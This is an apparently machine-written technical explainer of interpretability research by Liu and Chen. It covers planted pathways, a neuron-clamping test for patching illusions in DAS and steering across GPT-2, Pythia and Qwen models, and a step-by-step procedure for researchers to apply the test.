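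In-range pathways are harder to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 128 neurons can add up to 0.1 to the logit difference, and that about 30 are fully active on any natural prompt, for a total of 3. If an edit fully activates all 128, they add 12.8, but clamping changes nothing because each neuron is still within its range. Liu and Chen therefore first project each layer's activations onto a flat surface through the 30 nearest natural ones with the same answer. This helped considerably in the Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen, but results on the gender task in Qwen and GPT-2 were still close to guessing. The Qwen gender result rests on only 6 of 24 experiments, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes to score.

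The scores also vary more than the averages suggest. When Liu and Chen pooled the individual GPT-2 gender interventions, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on the visible types. Rerunning one GPT-2 experiment with the same code on different hardware lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66. The advantage over site distance is large and consistent enough to hold despite this variation, but the exact scores are unreliable.

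### What a trained search finds

The planted pathways also show how DAS behaves when a wrong mechanism is available. Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on the models with pathways and measured the share of successful patches that were pathway-dominated. The table gives the range over the visible types.

| Model | Gender task | Verb task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
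| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, gradient descent mostly found the planted pathways instead of the model's own mechanism. On the verb task in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, it rarely found them. These shares use the looser label, so they include some patches that would have succeeded without the pathways, though by a smaller margin. DAS found in-range pathways much less often, with shares of 6% to 25% on the gender task.

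Training DAS on the unmodified model doesn't fully prevent pathway-dominated successes. Liu and Chen took directions learned before they planted the pathways and applied them at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. On the gender task, 31% to 77% of successes were still pathway-dominated for the visible types. DAS couldn't have learned to exploit pathways that didn't exist during training, so overshooting is the likely cause.

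They also ran a restricted search to test for false successes. It excluded the 32 main directions of variation at the site and the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the genuine signal lies in the excluded part, any success must come from somewhere else. On the gender task with visible pathways, this search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. This reproduces the patching illusion of Makelov and colleagues at four model sizes, in a setting where the answer was known in advance.

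One repair worked well in GPT-2. Liu and Chen added a penalty to the DAS loss for moving later activations away from the ones that naturally accompany the intended answer. For visible pathways on the gender task, the pathway-dominated share of successes fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted search, where 92% to 100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated, because a penalty can steer the search towards the genuine mechanism only if the search can reach it. Nobody has yet tested this repair on the larger models.

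### How common the problem is in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can happen but not how often ordinary models contain them, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the unmodified models, adding the indirect object task in three of them. They counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin.

For whole-state patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any model and task, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B in this comparison. Restricted search also produced few suspicious successes. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when only the largest direction of variation and the usual DAS direction were excluded, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The more likely explanation for these successes is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded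 directions, as the critics of the patching illusion had argued.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When one or four main directions were excluded, about 31% of its restricted successes on the verb task were suspicious (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively), as were 12% to 14% on the gender task. All the suspicious successes came from patches at the last token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are active on natural prompts but had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because, without a planted pathway, they can't confirm that the model reached the answer by a mechanism it doesn't ordinarily use.

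The low rates are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to successes known to have used planted pathways. It flagged 80% to 94% of these successes when the pathway was visible, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range. If a fifth of all successes in an unmodified model depended on unnatural combinations of ordinary values, a test with a 2.6% detection rate would flag only about 0.5% of successes. The observed 0.8% is therefore good evidence that reliance on single units outside their range is rare in these tasks, but almost no evidence about reliance on unnatural combinations.

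The threshold can also miss visible pathways with weak effects. If an edit gives a logit difference of 1.5 and clamping changes it to −1, the answer depended on unusual activity. But with a natural margin of 4, the HPC is only 0.63. The planted pathways were designed to have strong effects, so the positive control probably overstates how often the test would detect weaker natural ones.

### Running the test

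A researcher can apply the same check to her own edit if the output is a choice between two answers.

1. Collect natural prompts on which the model gives each answer without any edit. Record the range of every later MLP neuron separately for each answer.
2. Clamp the neurons on other natural prompts that give the same answer. The margin should hardly change. If it does, the ranges are too narrow and the test will raise false alarms.
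3. Make the edit, and record the answer and the logit difference.
4. Repeat the edited run with every later neuron clamped to its range for the answer that the edit produced. Clamp layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped output of the one before.
5. Report the margin lost as a share of the typical natural margin, and whether the answer changes back.
6. Repeat the test with the local projection, to look for unnatural combinations.
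7. Plant a pathway of known strength and check that the test detects it.

The second step adds to the published method. Liu and Chen measured their ranges on the same templated prompts they edited, and they note that separate prompts would give a stricter reference.

A large loss means that the edited answer depended on activity that doesn't occur when the model gives this answer on the natural prompts. This is evidence against the claim that the edit used the model's own mechanism, though the feature may still control the output. A small loss rules out much less, because the published test clamps only MLP neurons at the last token and can miss a pathway that works through attention or at another position. In the two largest models, it also checks only every second layer. Later components may react to the clamping just as they react to an ablation, so the measured loss can be larger or smaller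 than the answer's real dependence on unusual activity.

Liu and Chen did not test clamping or ablating an SAE feature. The procedure is easy to apply to these edits, since it needs only an edited run and natural ranges, but its accuracy for them is unknown. For steering, it makes sense to apply the procedure at several points along the dose-response curve. If restricting activations to their natural ranges removes the effect of a war feature at ten times its natural maximum but not at half the maximum, the effect relies on unusual activity only at the higher dose. If it removes the effect at both, even the moderate edit relies on activity outside the ranges recorded when the model talks about war without intervention.
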